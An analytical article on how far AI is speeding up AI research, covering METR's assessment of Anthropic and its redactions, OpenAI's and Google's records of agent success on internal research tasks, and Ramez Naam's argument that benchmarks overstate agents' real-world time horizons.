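METR's findings about the work itself make a large effect from AI plausible but a complete handover of the work to AI unlikely. Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. According to Bot Mutiny, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". This is compatible with an automation index of 26% if Claude mostly leads the less important projects.

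#### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR's Ajeya Cotra, who describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, reads its findings and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company has already crossed the threshold. METR's central estimates don't quite support her if the test is whether research moves twice as fast as it would without AI. Suppose that progress is twice as fast as before and that 80% of the increase is due to AI. Without AI, progress would still be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplies it by

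$$\frac{2}{1.2} \approx 1.7.$$

Progress would have to be about 2.7 times the old rate for AI's effect to reach two, assuming the same 80% share. That is within METR's range but well above its central estimate.

The calculation may understate AI's effect, because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period. If it had made research 10% faster then, the 1.7 would become 1.8. The calculation also combines an acceleration measured over a year with a share that METR estimated for October, when AI was probably contributing more than it had at the start of that year. The figures are too rough to show whether Anthropic has passed the threshold, and Cotra may be giving weight to a trend that would soon take it past the threshold anyway.

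METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on that material, and its conclusions did depend on it. METR says that much of this evidence can be interpreted in more than one way, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it.

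The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, and METR has some ties to Anthropic. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. However, thezvi says that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and METR did publish an unwelcome finding. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes its conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

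Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up the company's research by an amount that is hard to determine. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

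His argument is reasonable for details of training methods. It is weaker for figures such as growth in headcount or in computing for experiments, which would help outsiders judge the cause without revealing to rivals how to train a model. Thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would at least let someone other than METR and Anthropic weigh the evidence. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of its pace of progress, including where it stands against the threshold.

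## Agents' success on everyday research tasks at OpenAI and Google

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often agents succeed at the work their own researchers give them. The figures come from records of ordinary use, so nobody chose the tasks as a test. Both companies sort the tasks by how long a person would need, so the results can be compared with METR's time horizons. Agents look much weaker in the companies' records than in METR's results.

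### OpenAI's records from January to July

On 6 September, OpenAI described how its research staff had used coding agents since January. It counts everybody in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. In January, the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, researchers were giving them more work of every kind, and their use for technical help and for monitoring training runs had grown notably. Fewer people were coming to the sessions where some teams helped colleagues with failing experiments, and one team had stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output.

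OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcome of each task, then grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long each would have taken a person. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but agents often needed help. In the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

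In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intervention figure doesn't contradict this claim, because the definition allows for help, but it does mean that the system is still far from being able to do these tasks unattended.

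### The November update

In November, OpenAI published the rates at which agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. They can't be combined with the September rates, which also counted successes that needed help.

Agents' success depends at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

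| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October. Agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure. It also mentions that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier missed some of these mistakes, the true rates are lower.

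### Google's assessment

Google's safety report for its model Gemini 4 Argon, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), includes a similar assessment of the automation of machine-learning research. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, but some parts of the work are becoming automated, with people still involved. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, so the companies may differ considerably or may be measuring different things.

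Google's chart of success by task length covers only one period, so it can't show whether its agents are improving. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi complains that, across the safety report as a whole, he often couldn't tell what the scores meant.

### Naam's comparison with METR's horizons

In November 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used both companies' data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do at work. He was already sceptical in September, before the November data came out, when he argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

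Naam estimates that the longest tasks at which agents succeed 80% of the time are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward because some of the failures may have come from ambiguous or unsolvable requests, or from errors in the agents' tools. Counting those failures would make the agents look less capable than they are.

Naam then compares these lengths with the 80% horizons he would expect from benchmarks. The expected horizon is 41 times as long for Google, which works out to about 6 hours, and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or about 9 hours. He extrapolated both horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index, using the rule that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five additional points. METR did not measure either one.

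The longest 80% horizon in the METR chart he discusses is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that figure reduces the gaps to a factor of 27 for Google and 15 for OpenAI. This comparison is also flawed, because Mythos Preview is another company's model and older than the agents in the October data. But GPT-6 Astra's reported result on METR's newer tasks implies about the same 80% horizon, if its success rate falls as steeply with task length as Claude Opus 4.5's. Extrapolation therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap at OpenAI, and a large gap remains without it.

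Naam also finds that *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, overestimates the length of real tasks by more than a factor of 100. That figure compares the data with a forecast that the project has since revised.

### Why the gap is so large

The two sets of task lengths may be based on people who are not equally familiar with the work. METR times people who are new to the code, and on issues from its own repository they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who knows the company's systems, a task listed at 16 minutes might take one of METR's testers between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. Naam acknowledges a difference of up to 10 times. Dividing his ratios by 10 leaves about 3 for OpenAI and 4 for Google, so this difference could explain most of the gap he found.

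This does not explain the gap, however, if the companies' estimates already give the time an ordinary engineer would need. Such time estimates are also rough, and the ones METR got from GPT-5 were usually longer than people's own estimates. If OpenAI's estimates are also too long, the gap is wider than Naam says.

Either way, a constant error in task lengths affects only the level of the horizons and not their doubling time.

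Unclear and impossible requests also shorten the measured horizons, and they affect the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one. If one request in ten can't succeed, the agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as Opus 4.5's, that reduces the 80% horizon to less than a third of its length, while the 50% horizon keeps about two thirds. If one request in five is impossible, even a perfect agent only just reaches 80%. Naam's adjustment is therefore reasonable, but his result is sensitive to its size. The trend changes little if the share of impossible requests stays constant, but if that share is growing, perhaps because researchers have become more ambitious, it would hide some of the agents' progress.

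Another difference is that nobody intervenes in a benchmark trial, whereas a researcher may interrupt an agent that would have finished by itself. The task then doesn't count as one the agent completed alone. This lowers the measured rate of unaided success and could also affect its trend. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's researchers were each running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. Someone running that many agents can't watch each one closely, so some of the rise in unaided success may come from people intervening less.

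At least one difference favours the agents in the companies' records. OpenAI's September analysis covered only tasks whose outcome it could establish, which probably excluded much open-ended research. Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested such work in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, giving agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and two cases are too few to give a success rate, but the results suggest that open-ended research is harder for agents than the work OpenAI counted.

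METR and *AI 2027* had anticipated some of this. METR recommends reading its horizons as the time a newcomer would take, and Naam credits *AI 2027* with saying that lengths measured on benchmarks might differ significantly from real ones. Neither position settles how large the difference should be.

### Whether the gap is growing

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that, at the 80% standard, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict, and a constant error in task lengths can't explain the slower growth.

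OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Place the tasks of two to four hours at 170 minutes and the tasks of four to eight hours at twice that, which are the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. For October, METR's formula then gives a steepness of

$$\beta = \ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 0.459$$

and horizons of

$$h_{50} = 170 \times 2^{-0.160/0.459} \approx 133 \text{ min}, \qquad h_{80} = \frac{133}{2^{1.386/0.459}} \approx 16 \text{ min}.$$

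The last figure includes no adjustment, so its match with Naam's is a coincidence. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes.

In seven months, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the pace reported for METR's newer tasks, both would have grown almost fourfold. OpenAI's records therefore show somewhat slower progress than METR's newer tasks at the 50% threshold and much slower progress at 80%.

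The 80% figures are the less reliable of the two, because they lie far below the two-hour tasks that the calculation starts from. They barely moved because success rose more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. If a constant 10% of requests were impossible for the agents, that would not be enough to explain this.

Changes in what researchers delegate might explain it, and OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed. A changing mix could bias the trend in either direction. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work of the same length, which would hide progress. Researchers may also learn what agents are good at and give them more of it. Monitoring training runs was among the fastest-growing uses in OpenAI's September post, and it has the highest success rate in the November one. Suppose agents had only two tasks: monitoring runs, with a 79% success rate, and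 writing code for running finished models, with a 25% success rate. If monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

As Naam claims, agents clearly do worse on researchers' requests than their benchmark horizons would lead a manager to expect. His claim that this gap is growing has weaker support, because it rests on a few months of data from one company, whose tasks were changing at the same time. Google's data can't confirm the growth because they cover only one period, and Anthropic's R&D Automation Index can't because it measures Claude's share of the work instead of success by task length.

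### What records of use add to a benchmark

Benchmarks leave out requests that make no sense, tools that break and instructions that only a colleague would understand. Records of use include all of these, so they are a better guide to how often agents finish the jobs people give them. They also show which jobs people never delegate.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The researchers may overrate the agents, as the developers in METR's first trial did. But an agent that fails half of its two-hour tasks can still be very useful to someone who can quickly spot the failures and has other work to do while it runs.

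A fixed benchmark is better for measuring improvement because every model gets the same tasks, so changes in what people ask for can't affect the score. Outsiders can also run some benchmarks, whereas only OpenAI can check its classifier against the original sessions.

OpenAI could combine the two methods by saving a sample of its researchers' requests from March, with the code as it stood then, and giving both to each new model. The requests would be as messy as real work, and because they would stay the same, any rise in success would have to come from the agents.
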